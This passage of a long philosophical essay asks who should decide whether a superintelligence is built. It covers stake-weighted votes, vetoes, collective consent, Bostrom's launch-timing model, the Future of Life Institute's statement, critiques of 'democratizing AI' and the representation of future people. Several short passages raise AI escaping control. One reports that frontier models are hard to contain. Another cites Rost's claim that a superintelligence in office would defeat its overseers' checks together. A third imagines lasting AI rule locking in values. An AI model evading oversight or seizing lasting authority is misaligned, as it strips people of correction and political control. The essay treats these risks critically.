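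Arrhenius would answer, as he does about electorates, that we can use an ideal even if we can only approximate it. He says it would be silly to reject the idea of a tall person because nobody can measure height perfectly. This answer helps when the stakes are clearly unequal, as between a town next to a chemical plant and one 500 miles away, but much less when experts' estimates of the main risk differ a hundredfold.

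Uncertainty also creates a problem in the formula itself. With the shared risk, the 16 suppliers each had a stake of zero and lost their votes, because a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 99 cancel out on average. It seems wrong to say that the chance of becoming slightly richer leaves someone with no stake in a decision that might kill her. One could instead average the size of the possible effects, whether good or bad, which would give each supplier a stake of 1.98. But the theorem would then no longer guarantee that the option with the greater expected total wins.

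People also disagree about what they have at stake. One patient may see superintelligence as her only hope of a cure, while another with the same illness thinks life under such a system would be worthless. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that a person's interests depend partly on her own view of what matters, and see nothing wrong with voters acting on conflicting but reasonably informed beliefs. But if people who say they have more at stake get extra votes, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. A company building superintelligence could also increase its real stakes by borrowing heavily and betting everything on the project. It would then have far more to lose from a pause, but its owners shouldn't get more power over the decision for making that bet.

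Berndt Rasmussen calls the theorem's setting highly idealised, since it needs a planner who assesses every stake correctly. She mentions other voting methods that let people judge their own stakes. With storable votes, everyone gets the same number of votes for a series of decisions and can save them for the ones that matter most to them. In logrolling, voters trade support across issues. Both methods discourage exaggeration, because a vote used on one decision is not available for the next. But they work only if more decisions will follow. If people thought that building a superintelligence might be the last important decision humans took, they would all use all their votes on it, and the result would be the same as if each person had one vote.

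Equal votes may be the best approximation for this decision. We don't know how much any given person would gain or lose from superintelligence, but nearly everyone's life and freedom may depend on it. That is a reason to treat the stakes as roughly equal until someone shows that they differ. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle would then call for one vote per person in a worldwide electorate. They believe the principle "cries out for" some kind of world government, because so many issues now have worldwide consequences.

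### Unequal votes among equal citizens

Some relational egalitarians, who hold that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, would reject unequal voting weights even if everyone's stakes were known. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) explain in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice…* that many relational egalitarians value democracy because it is part of relating as equals. Two of them, Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, object that different voting weights would make citizens unequal. For example, a woman with one vote might well feel insulted if the owner of an AI company had twenty.

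History gives her some reason to. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes because he thought they judged public questions better, and this ranks some citizens above others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme and argue that weighting votes by stakes doesn't rank people, since the same woman would have more votes than the owner on a decision that mattered more to her. They think equal votes can themselves be disrespectful, because people with a lot to lose are then "unduly submitted to the will of the unconcerned or the less concerned". Andreas Bengtson, in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* (2020), agrees that people with different voting weights can still relate as equals, and thinks unequal votes are sometimes more just.

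This reply works best when there are many decisions and different people get extra weight each time. In a body that dealt only with AI, the same few owners and investors might have the largest stakes year after year. Their extra votes would then look like a mark of higher rank, whatever theory justified them.

Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, instead think that everyone should have enough of a say, which need not mean an equal say. But what a vote is worth depends on how many votes other people have. Having one vote makes you a dictator if nobody else has any, and a second-class citizen if everyone else has two. They conclude that in practice only equal votes are likely to give everyone enough. In the first version of the example, each owner has about 11% of the total weight and each of the 80 has about 0.6%. If 0.6% isn't enough of a say, having no vote is plainly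 worse.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that existing elections already use unequal weights, because they give one vote to each person in the electorate and none to anyone else. Someone who objects to giving an owner twenty votes and a Peruvian only one should object even more to the present arrangement, which gives the Peruvian none.

### Votes, vetoes and other kinds of influence

People can have unequal influence without having unequal votes. Arrhenius suggests that a person might be entitled to a vote, a veto, a part in the discussion or a right to make proposals, depending on how the decision affects her. He uses this to answer Nozick's example of four men who propose to the same woman. She has a veto over whom she marries, while the suitors may plead their case and send flowers, which she is free to ignore.

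A veto protects people whom a weighted vote could sacrifice. Suppose building would harm one person by 50, because it destroyed her health, and benefit 99 others by 1 each. Building wins by 99 to 50. Giving priority to the badly off might change this result, but not if enough people gained. A veto would enforce a limit endorsed by Angell and Huseby, who also favour proportional votes. They hold that people's equal moral worth rules out sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases.

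But we can't give a veto to everyone who bears a risk. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people could veto superintelligence and only one in a million did, there would be about 8,200 vetoes, and nobody could ever build it, however safe it became. A workable veto would have to belong to a court or to representatives of large groups, such as the people of each continent. Such a veto would also favour waiting, so a patient who needs a cure would have reason to oppose it.

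In a small body, a vote may give its holder no power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a voter with one vote who faces three others with two votes each. Any two of the others have a majority of the seven votes, so the single vote never affects the result. If four governments ran an AI council with these weights, the smallest could vote but never change a decision. It would be better off with a veto on a few matters, or the right to put proposals on the agenda.

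The right to propose can matter more than the weight of a vote. Suppose the company in the example could build later, with safeguards that removed the shared risk. The owners would gain 15 each compared with waiting, the suppliers would gain 1 each, and the other 80 would lose nothing. This option beats waiting by 76 to 0, and beats building now by 176 to 16. But if only the owners can make proposals, they may offer the others a choice between building now and not building. The others will choose not to build, and building later, which would leave nobody worse off than waiting, will never come to a vote.

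Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, calls it natural to make influence proportional to how much a decision affects someone. He further widens the idea of influence by separating active from passive influence, and direct from indirect. In his example of wages, workers have active, direct influence when they bargain with an employer, and active, indirect influence when they elect politicians who raise the minimum wage. They have passive, direct influence if generous welfare benefits allow them to refuse bad jobs, because employers then have to take account of their interests. They have passive, indirect influence if their community thinks badly of employers who underpay. Fung holds that an organization should offer at least one of these four kinds of influence to everyone whose important interests it affects regularly or deeply.

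This standard is practical for ordinary AI products. A user who dislikes a chatbot's political opinions can switch to another, and the risk of losing her gives the company a reason to listen, so no worldwide vote is needed. But leaving works only if it gets people away from the harm. Someone who stops using a company's products is still exposed to a superintelligence that escapes the company's control.

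Passive influence also seems too weak for that decision. If engineers refuse to work on a reckless project because their profession would despise them for it, they protect a farmer in Peru, who has some influence in Fung's sense. But she hasn't authorized anyone, and she can't do anything if the engineers change their minds. Fung says influence must be strong enough and fairly distributed to count as democratic.

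Whether a say in an organization is worth having also depends on what the organization can do. If the farmer got a seat on the board of one AI company, she might persuade it to pause, but she couldn't stop its rivals. If she wants all of them to pause, she needs influence over the governments that could require it.

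## Views on which a wider vote is not the answer

Most of the views discussed so far would give the farmer in Peru a vote. Suppose every adult in the world votes on whether to build a superintelligence, 60% approve, and she is among the 40% who don't. She faces the same risk of death as if nobody had asked her. Some people think this would still wrong her, because no majority may gamble with the lives of people who refuse. Others object to the search for a rule about who votes, because they doubt that one rule could be right for every decision.

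### Gambling with other people's lives

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether he should jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you would say no.

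Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. The model would do far more good than saving five minutes. But it put eight billion lives at risk, compared with four in the taxi, nobody knew the probability of disaster, and Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the people he might kill. Häggström dated the paper 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. Humanity's survival does not show that the release was safe, since most taxis would also survive a jump that kills 1% of the time.

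There is a precedent for such a gamble. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, the physicists of the Manhattan Project thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question more closely, and their report, dated 1946, after the test, still called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge had gone ahead without knowing, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

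The taxi also shows why a vote might not be enough. Suppose the driver and two passengers want to jump and the third passenger doesn't. It seems wrong for the driver to go ahead just because he won the vote three to one. He should let her out first or wait for the bridge. He needs her consent, and taking part in a vote she loses is not consent. Laura Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* has a milder example, in which a neighbourhood holds a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify its streets. One resident has no interest in the scheme and doesn't vote, and the scheme passes. Valentini thinks merely having had a vote does not oblige this resident to pay.

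Nobody could opt out of the effects of a superintelligence. In medicine, informed consent means that the doctor explains the risks and the patient may refuse. Häggström discusses an argument by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about extending this idea to large engineering projects. Giving everyone affected a veto would amount to a ban, and Häggström adds that it would stop the technological progress behind much of the world's wealth. Without a veto, people can't refuse, and Hansson thinks we should then stop calling it informed consent.

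Häggström accepts this and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He thinks this would take elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters knew the subject well. Some months later, in *Full speed ahead!*, he wrote that consent from everyone would be too much to ask, but that consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" was a reasonable minimum.

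So Häggström ends up asking for a very wide vote. If a solid majority means 60%, about 3.3 billion people could refuse and still face the risk. This "collective consent" may be the best available, but it isn't the consent the third passenger was entitled to.

### How much risk is too much

The strict view is more plausible if it applies only to serious risks. Häggström would let the taxi driver try a manoeuvre that had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone, since crossing a street is far more dangerous. He thinks crossing a street also carries a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. People impose small risks on one another all day, and most gain from living in a society that allows it.

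Someone then has to say where serious risks begin. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, and won't forbid such a risk on that basis alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the limit as a matter of individual judgement. He calls the highest chance of human extinction from AI that someone would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%, because he hopes AI would save us from other causes of extinction. Häggström doesn't state his own, but says that current risks, which he puts in double-digit percentages, are far above it, and that developers should have to prove otherwise before they release a model.

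He also warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If every release by every company is allowed to carry a 2% risk, the chance that humanity survives them all falls below one half at the 35th release. The limit makes sense only if it covers the whole course of AI development, which no single company controls.

Faust parameters also differ between people. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself, but that gives him no right to accept it for someone whose limit is 0.01%. If the most cautious person sets the limit for everyone, the result is again a universal veto. Any higher limit overrides someone's limit. The strict view was supposed to take the decision away from the majority, but it still needs a way to choose one limit for everyone.

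### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public demand for consent came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, and sets two conditions for lifting it:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

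The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* include five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. An early count on the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 in 2026, or about one for every 61,000 people in the world. Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium early that year, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026).

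The first condition requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build a superintelligence safely, not just that they could. Whether they will depends partly on how companies and governments behave under pressure, and computer scientists have no special authority on that. The condition also gives scientists a veto over ending the ban, without specifying which scientists. If employees of AI companies count, the industry has a say in lifting the ban on its own work. A small group of sceptics could also keep the ban in force for decades if consensus means near-unanimity.

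"Buy-in" is even vaguer. The institute complained in its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent", but the Statement itself calls for buy-in, which could mean no more than approval in an opinion poll.

The Statement also leaves open which public has to approve. Its organizers released it with a poll of American adults. Futurism's *Steves Unite* reports that about 64% thought nobody should build superintelligence until someone had proved it safe or controllable. If the same poll found in 2030 that 64% were ready to lift the ban, that would be strong buy-in from a country with 4% of the world's people. Since the Statement cites possible human extinction among its reasons, it is hard to see why the other 96% shouldn't have a say too.

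On the most demanding reading, buy-in would mean something like Häggström's solid majority of humanity in a recent vote with a known threshold. A patient can withdraw consent until the operation begins, but people who approved of a superintelligence could not withdraw theirs once it was out of their control. A vote taken ten years before the launch, on a system nobody had yet designed, would therefore be worth little.

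### What waiting costs

A ban until most of the world agrees could last a long time, and people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make the world take extinction from AI seriously. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths.

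His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

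The choice is more realistic if people can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of dying now, m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

or at once if it is already lower. With his figures for mortality, and safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the results are as follows.

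| Risk if launched today | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | About 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | About 9 years | 19% |

When the risk of catastrophe is 19%, another year of safety work would lower it by about two percentage points. But the average person in the model has about a 2% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, so waiting longer has no net benefit.

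These short waits depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that 40 remaining years of life mean a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or only about 0.76% of humanity, because most people alive are still far from old age. With that rate in the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk from launching has fallen to about 6%. A project whose risk starts at 20% should then wait closer to ten years than to eight months.

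In Bostrom's fuller models, valuing distant years less usually favours waiting, at least if life after the launch would be no better than now. Caution about risking the life one already has also favours waiting, while a much better life after the launch favours speed. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that the finished system is safe before its launch. Mills reports that the strongest unreleased models are hard to contain, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

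He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. It counts only people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this standpoint was correct, only that it might be part of a better one.

A pause could also do harm beyond the lives lost by waiting. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving, progress after the pause might be sudden and more dangerous. A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become oppressive. Bostrom suggests that a temporary ban might also become permanent, because the people with influence over the launch may always be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group has reason to wait a little longer.

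The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. Surgery normally requires the patient's consent, and a surgeon who operated on an unwilling man to raise his life expectancy would be committing a crime. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also thinks ordinary people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

In Bostrom's comparison, everyone undergoes the same operation, but not everyone has the same illness. He says that, other things being equal, old, sick and poor people should prefer an early launch, and young or comfortable people a later one. An 80-year-old woman with cancer may want superintelligence this year, even at a 20% risk, because she expects to be dead by next year. Her 20-year-old grandson can wait until it is much safer. Any launch date exposes one of them to a danger that he or she would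 have refused.

### Killing and failing to save

Many people would say that deaths from a failed launch are a stronger objection than deaths during a delay. If a company builds a superintelligence that kills the grandson, the company has killed him, but if it builds nothing and the grandmother dies of cancer, it didn't cause her death. She has no right to be saved by a method that might kill her grandson. Waiting also keeps the choice open for everyone who survives, since they can still build a superintelligence later.

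A government ban is a harder case than a company's own decision to stop, because the government prevents someone else from attempting a rescue. But preventing a rescue isn't always killing. If an ambulance driver wants to save time by driving through a crowd, the police officer who stops him hasn't killed the patient.

Bostrom's paper suggests the opposite answer. He responds to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. Both choices are dangerous in different ways, and a government that chooses a policy for everyone is responsible for the deaths from building it and the deaths from delay. We would not excuse a regulator who blocked a safe vaccine for ten years on the grounds that the virus caused the deaths. The people who die during a delay did not consent to it either.

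If this second answer is right, consent can't settle the matter. The grandson could veto the launch and the grandmother could veto the wait, so neither would be permissible. We would have to compare the gains and losses or take a vote, and would again have to ask who votes. The claim that no majority may impose a risk of death therefore depends on a moral difference between imposing a danger and failing to remove one.

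There probably is such a difference, although it matters less as the risk gets smaller. The vaccine example is persuasive because the vaccine is safe. If it had a 10% chance of killing everyone, including people who refused to take it, a regulator who blocked it would be doing her job. But suppose the risk from a superintelligence were one in a million. The expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, little more than the number of people who die of ordinary causes in an hour. If the system would prevent most ordinary deaths, delaying it for years because some people objected would be very hard to justify. So the farmer in Peru has a strong complaint against a majority that exposes her to a 10% risk, and hardly any against one that exposes her to a risk of one in a million. A vote seems a reasonable way to decide when the risk is that small, but a vote in favour wouldn't be enough to justify a risk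 as high as 10%.

### Democracy as one tool among several

The argument from consent limits what voters may do. Valentini objects to an earlier assumption, that there is one correct way to pick the voters. She separates three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should make it (what they should consider and whom they should consult), and what the right decision is.

Valentini deliberately uses small examples for the first question. If Marc gives money to charity, he should choose the charity, because the money is his and a gift has to be voluntary. When a university hires a lecturer, the whole department might vote, or a committee might choose, perhaps with outside experts. A department vote makes more people feel responsible for the choice but could worsen old quarrels, while a committee is quicker but might choose less well. Valentini thinks the better procedure depends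 on the department.

She treats democracy in the same way. By democracy she means a set of institutions that includes universal suffrage, free and fair elections and broadly majoritarian voting. In her view, these institutions are justified where they serve other values, such as equality, peace, stability and respect for basic rights. In a country so divided that elections would lead to chaos, the same values are reasons not to hold them yet. She therefore thinks we should ask which distribution of power is justified in the case at hand, given what people can put into practice, rather than which is most democratic.

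Jeremy Waldron considers it undemocratic for unelected judges to strike down laws, while Ronald Dworkin thought it could be democratic if the judges protected equality. Valentini thinks the word "democratic" confuses this dispute, and that judicial review should be judged by whether it protects important values better than the alternatives. Suppose an international court could stop any training run that exposed the world to a serious risk, even if a worldwide vote had approved it by 60% to 40%. By her standard, the court's power to overrule voters would not be a decisive objection to it, and that power might protect the minority who voted against the run.

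She finds the all-affected principle more useful as advice on how to decide. Nozick's woman should be considerate towards the suitors she rejects, even though they get no vote. But even as advice, the principle doesn't hold in general. The candidates for a lectureship have more at stake than anyone else, and the committee should treat them fairly, but it shouldn't choose the one who needs the job most.

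### Brexit and the American election

In 2016, Valentini was an Italian citizen living in the United Kingdom. She could not vote in either the Brexit referendum or the US presidential election. Both exclusions troubled her, and she asks why the first troubled her considerably more.

Her stake in the result doesn't explain it. She could escape Brexit by moving, and later moved to Germany, but she doubted that anyone could escape the effects of a Trump presidency. If being affected gives people a claim to vote, the American election should have troubled her at least as much. Being subject to the law doesn't explain it much better, since she could be punished under British or American law if she stole in either country. Her attachment to Britain doesn't explain it either, because she had never minded being unable to vote in British general elections.

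One of her two other reasons is feasibility. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote in the referendum, but the United States could not have let everyone affected by its election vote without destroying the present system of states. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so the United States did not wrong her by leaving her out.

The other reason is that EU citizens had moved to Britain in good faith, with rights that EU law guaranteed, and British voters then changed the terms without them. Many hadn't applied for British citizenship because those rights seemed secure. Valentini concedes that the point is arguable, because the terms had always included each member state's right to leave the Union.

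Valentini's feelings about the two votes are weak evidence, since they are one person's, and she offers them only as provisional. But her general claim doesn't depend on them. If several considerations bear on who should decide, we should expect each simple principle to fail in some cases, and the earlier examples of the intruder and the exam suggest that they do.

The Peruvian farmer may have a complaint about superintelligence even though a worldwide vote is as impracticable as letting her vote for the American president. Americans had to elect somebody in November 2016, whether or not the rest of the world could take part, but nobody has to build a superintelligence by a certain date. A doctor may operate on an unconscious man without his consent if he would otherwise die within the hour, but not if the operation can wait until he wakes up. So the difficulty of asking everyone excuses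 a developer only if building can't wait. Bostrom comes close to arguing that it can't. He may be right about people who are about to die, but most people alive could wait some years.

The point about changed terms also applies to superintelligence, but less well. People choose careers, have children and save for old age on the assumption that human beings will go on running the world. A company that ended human control would change the terms for everyone, and far more than Brexit did. But the EU residents had legal guarantees, while nobody promised the farmer that technology would not change her way of life. Electricity and the internet also changed the terms without a vote. The argument works best for a grant of lasting authority to AI, because that would take away political rights that people already have.

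If stability, equality, safety and feasibility all matter, people will weigh them differently, and Valentini's approach includes no procedure for deciding whose weighing counts. OpenAI's managers could sincerely conclude that the present arrangement is justified because they know the technology and can act fast. A single principle at least gives outsiders a standard that the managers can't adjust to suit themselves.

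### The case against "democratizing AI"

The most direct attack on wider votes in AI comes from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Many writers want more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from research to everyday use. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, gives five objections to this:

- The call has weak foundations, because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy.
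- It is redundant, because other institutions already govern much of what AI does.
- Participation takes a great deal of time and money, which leads to injustices of its own.
- It is morally short-sighted, and people who concentrate on one technology overlook other problems.
- It is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that prompted the call.

He would prefer to make existing agencies and executives more democratic in the way they work.

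These are good objections for ordinary products. Suppose a bank uses an AI system that unfairly refuses loans to women. The women need a law against discrimination and a regulator who enforces it, and most countries have both. A citizens' assembly on the bank's software would cost money, and it would probably attract people with free evenings rather than those with two jobs. Most of its members might also see nothing wrong with the system.

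A related argument concerns AI companies, where some reformers want the public to help design AI systems or sit on the boards that oversee them. Opponents of an equal say for outsiders point out that being affected is only one possible ground for membership of a demos. Employees, unlike most outsiders, share a working culture and have to obey the company's managers or leave. Outsiders' advice may well improve the company's decisions, but the company can take advice without giving them equal votes. Hardly anyone objects to outsiders having some influence, and companies already let them test products, but reformers who want equal power for outsiders need a much stronger reason than the fact that the products affect people.

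On this view, giving workers more power over managers might do more good than giving the public a vote in the company, because a company that ignores its own safety staff is unlikely to listen to outsiders. But workers may support a dangerous project too, particularly if they own shares, and then only control from outside will help. The argument against giving outsiders a vote within the company therefore still allows elected governments to regulate it.

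In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in general, identifying eight arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible at first but that they consider misconceptions. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means, which may explain part of the dispute. Himmelreich opposes wider participation but wants more democratic agencies, so some who favour "democratizing AI" could accept much of what he proposes.

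### From chatbots to superintelligence

Himmelreich's objections are much weaker when the decision is whether to build a superintelligence. Wider participation would not be redundant, because no existing body can forbid a dangerous training run everywhere. People would take part in one decision, or a few, rather than in thousands of small ones that would exhaust them, and far more depends on it. The decision also needs legitimacy in a way that a company's choice of tone for its chatbot does not, because a system with lasting authority would rule everyone.

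His point about remedies can even support giving people a say. A woman who is refused a loan wants fair treatment, and a vote is a roundabout way to get it. But when a company puts people's lives at risk without asking them, their complaint is that they were not asked. Giving them a say answers that complaint directly, though so would not building the system.

The charge of short-sightedness does apply here. Voters who considered only the danger of superintelligence might overlook the people who would die because of a delay, or the harm that an enforced ban could do. But a small group of executives can also be short-sighted, and they have more money at stake.

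The argument about company votes applies here only in part. The farmer doesn't need an equal say in how OpenAI designs its models or hires its staff. Her claim is about whether the company may expose her to a serious risk at all, and its employees have no more right than its managers to decide that for her. If the taxi firm's drivers all voted to jump bridges, the passengers could still refuse. In Miller's terms, the farmer can ask to narrow the scope of the company's decisions without joining its constituency.

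*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) argues that superintelligence would have distinctive features, and that some considerations therefore deserve extra weight in policy about it. Rost identifies one such feature that matters for Himmelreich's alternative, which is that a superintelligence in public office would understand its overseers far better than they understood it. Democracies hand power to unelected central banks, courts and regulators, and this works because legislators can watch these bodies, judge their results and take the power back. Rost tests the idea of giving a superintelligence such power against six requirements, including accountability and the possibility of correction, and finds structural failures in four. In ordinary institutions, one check can make up for another that fails. With a superintelligence, the checks would tend to fail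 together, because each needs people who can tell what the system is doing.

This difficulty arises only after somebody has built the system and given it power. Until then, the regulator is dealing with a company run by people, and it can inspect the company's computers and fine its managers. The better agencies that Himmelreich proposes could therefore do a lot to regulate decisions to build and release the system. They would protect much less against a decision to give a superintelligence lasting authority, because they would then need the system's cooperation to correct it.

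## People not yet born and AIs not yet made

If people gave a superintelligence authority that they couldn't take back, it would also rule everyone born afterwards. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, as many people will be born in the next 63 years as are alive now. None of them can vote today, yet they seem to qualify under both main principles for choosing the voters, one based on who is affected by a decision and the other on who is bound by it. Decisions about the climate or nuclear waste affect people in the next century, and a law that stays in force binds people born long after parliament passed it.

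People not yet born will be able to repeal ordinary laws they dislike once they grow up. They cannot repeal a debt or the loss of a species, but they can usually get rid of a bad tax. Lock-in would take that power away. *Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* argues that democracy involves taking turns at governing and being governed, and that whoever takes a turn agrees in principle that others, including later generations, will govern afterwards. A generation that installed a permanent ruler would deny later generations their turn.

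Dictators have tried to impose their values on future generations, but they grow old and die, and their successors often change course. An AI system need not age, so it could go on enforcing the values of 2030 in 2330, even if by then everyone living under it thought those values absurd or cruel.

### Can people take part before they exist?

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, sets out an argument that he thinks many writers assume without stating:

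1. Everyone whom a decision affects should take part in it.
2. Our ordinary political decisions affect future people.
3. We have no way of including future people in our decisions.
4. So the all-affected principle is wrong, or at least utopian.

Tännsjö rejects the proposal to include only those who can take part, because the people with the most at stake may be among those left out, and the result would be biased in favour of those included. He suggests that it might then be better to include nobody. That goes too far, because the living care about their children and grandchildren, so a vote of everyone alive would probably protect later generations better than a decision by a few executives.

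Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed in 1983 that legislatures reserve some seats for proxies who represent future generations. They pointed out that lawyers and trustees already act for people who are dead and for descendants who don't exist yet. Tännsjö calls the proposal a non-starter as political representation, because future people can't hold such representatives responsible. A proxy could vote for whatever AI companies want and then take a job at one, and the people he represents couldn't vote him out.

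The same is true of a baby's guardian, and nobody concludes that babies' interests shouldn't count. But a court can remove a guardian who spends a child's inheritance, because it can check the accounts and most people agree on what a child needs. It would be much harder to show that a proxy had betrayed people in the 23rd century. Real institutions of this kind have also been weak. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, but Israel abandoned its commission for them, and such bodies can usually do little when a government ignores them.

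### Do our decisions affect them?

Tännsjö would rather reject the argument's second step and deny that we affect people who live several generations from now. He relies on a point about identity that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Who a child is depends on which egg and sperm she came from, and therefore on exactly when her parents conceived her. A major policy changes whom people meet, whom they marry and when they have children. Parfit thought that three centuries after a community chose a policy, it might contain nobody who would have been born if it had chosen differently.

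Nearly all distant future people are contingent people, who will exist under one option and not under the other. Suppose we bury nuclear waste carelessly, and people 300 years from now have shorter lives because of it. If we had been careful, other people would have existed instead, so these people would not have lived longer. As long as their lives are worth living, Tännsjö argues, they have no reason of their own to wish that we had chosen differently. Individuals can occasionally harm an identifiable future person, for example by hiding a can of poisoned food that someone eats centuries later, but he thinks this matters little in politics.

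A decision to build a superintelligence would quickly disturb people's lives, so this reasoning would exclude almost everyone conceived more than a few months later. Tännsjö still thinks it may be wrong to bury the waste carelessly, even if this wrongs nobody in particular. If so, counting votes by interests is the wrong way to decide, and he would have living voters look for the morally right answer instead. He cites a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, which implies that if voters judge independently and are right more often than not, a larger group is more likely to be right. If each voter has a 51% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%.

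But if each voter has only a 49% chance of being right, the theorem also implies that the majority of 10,001 voters will be wrong about 98% of the time. When the interests of the living conflict with those of their descendants, the living have a reason to misjudge the matter and will tend to make the same mistake. The theorem is therefore least reassuring in the cases where future people most need protection.

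The all-subjected principle largely avoids the problem about identity, because it doesn't compare a person's life with what it would otherwise have been. If a woman's parents met only because a dictator forced their villages to move, she owes him her existence, but she is still subject to his laws. Likewise, people born under a permanent AI ruler would be subject to it even if none of them would have existed without it.

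### Arrhenius's theorem

Another response to Tännsjö is to say that we can benefit people by bringing them into existence, provided that their lives are good. Arrhenius works out what follows if these people have a vote. He imagines that every possible future person has an ideal proxy, whom he calls a guardian angel, and who votes for whatever is best for that person. He then extends Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result about stake-weighted voting, which covered only a fixed group of people, to choices that change who will exist. He keeps their rules for living voters, with stakes measured in welfare, and adds two assumptions about future people:

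- Each proxy's vote has a weight equal to the stake of the person represented.
- If a person exists under only one option, her stake is her welfare under that option.

In effect, the second assumption gives a person a welfare of zero wherever she doesn't exist. Let *a* be a person's welfare under option A and *b* her welfare under option B, with zero for non-existence. If *a* is larger, her vote adds *a* − *b* to A's side. If *b* is larger, it adds *b* − *a* to B's side. Either way, it changes A's lead over B by *a* − *b*. Adding this up for everyone gives

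A's lead = (sum of all *a*) − (sum of all *b*).

So A wins exactly when the total welfare under A is greater. Total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, ranks the options in the same way. Arrhenius doesn't assume that theory; the ranking follows from giving everyone with a stake votes in proportion to that stake. The result is the same if some voters ignore their own interests and vote for the general good, since this only adds votes to the option that would have won anyway.

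Suppose under option A there will be 10 future people with very good lives, each with a welfare of 90. Under option B there will be 1,000 different future people with lives barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1. Eight people are alive now, and each would lose 10 units of welfare under B.

| Who votes | Stake of each | Votes for | Weight if existing can be better than never existing | Weight if it can't |
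|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 living people | 10 | A | 80 | 80 |
| Proxies for the 10 people under A | 90 | A | 900 | 0 |
| Proxies for the 1,000 people under B | 1 | B | 1,000 | 0 |
| Result | | | B wins, 1,000 to 980 | A wins, 80 to 0 |

If existing can be better than never existing, B wins, even though it is worse for everyone alive and the people it creates have much poorer lives than the people under A would have had. The living could block B only if each of them stood to lose more than 12.5. If B created 10,000 people instead of 1,000, each would have to stand to lose more than 1,137.5. However much the living stand to lose, enough barely happy people would outvote them.

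Parfit called the claim that such a population would be better the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people find it hard to believe. Arrhenius leaves open how to interpret its appearance here. One could take it as proof that this way of representing future people is absurd, or as a new argument for the Repugnant Conclusion that starts partly from democratic ideas.

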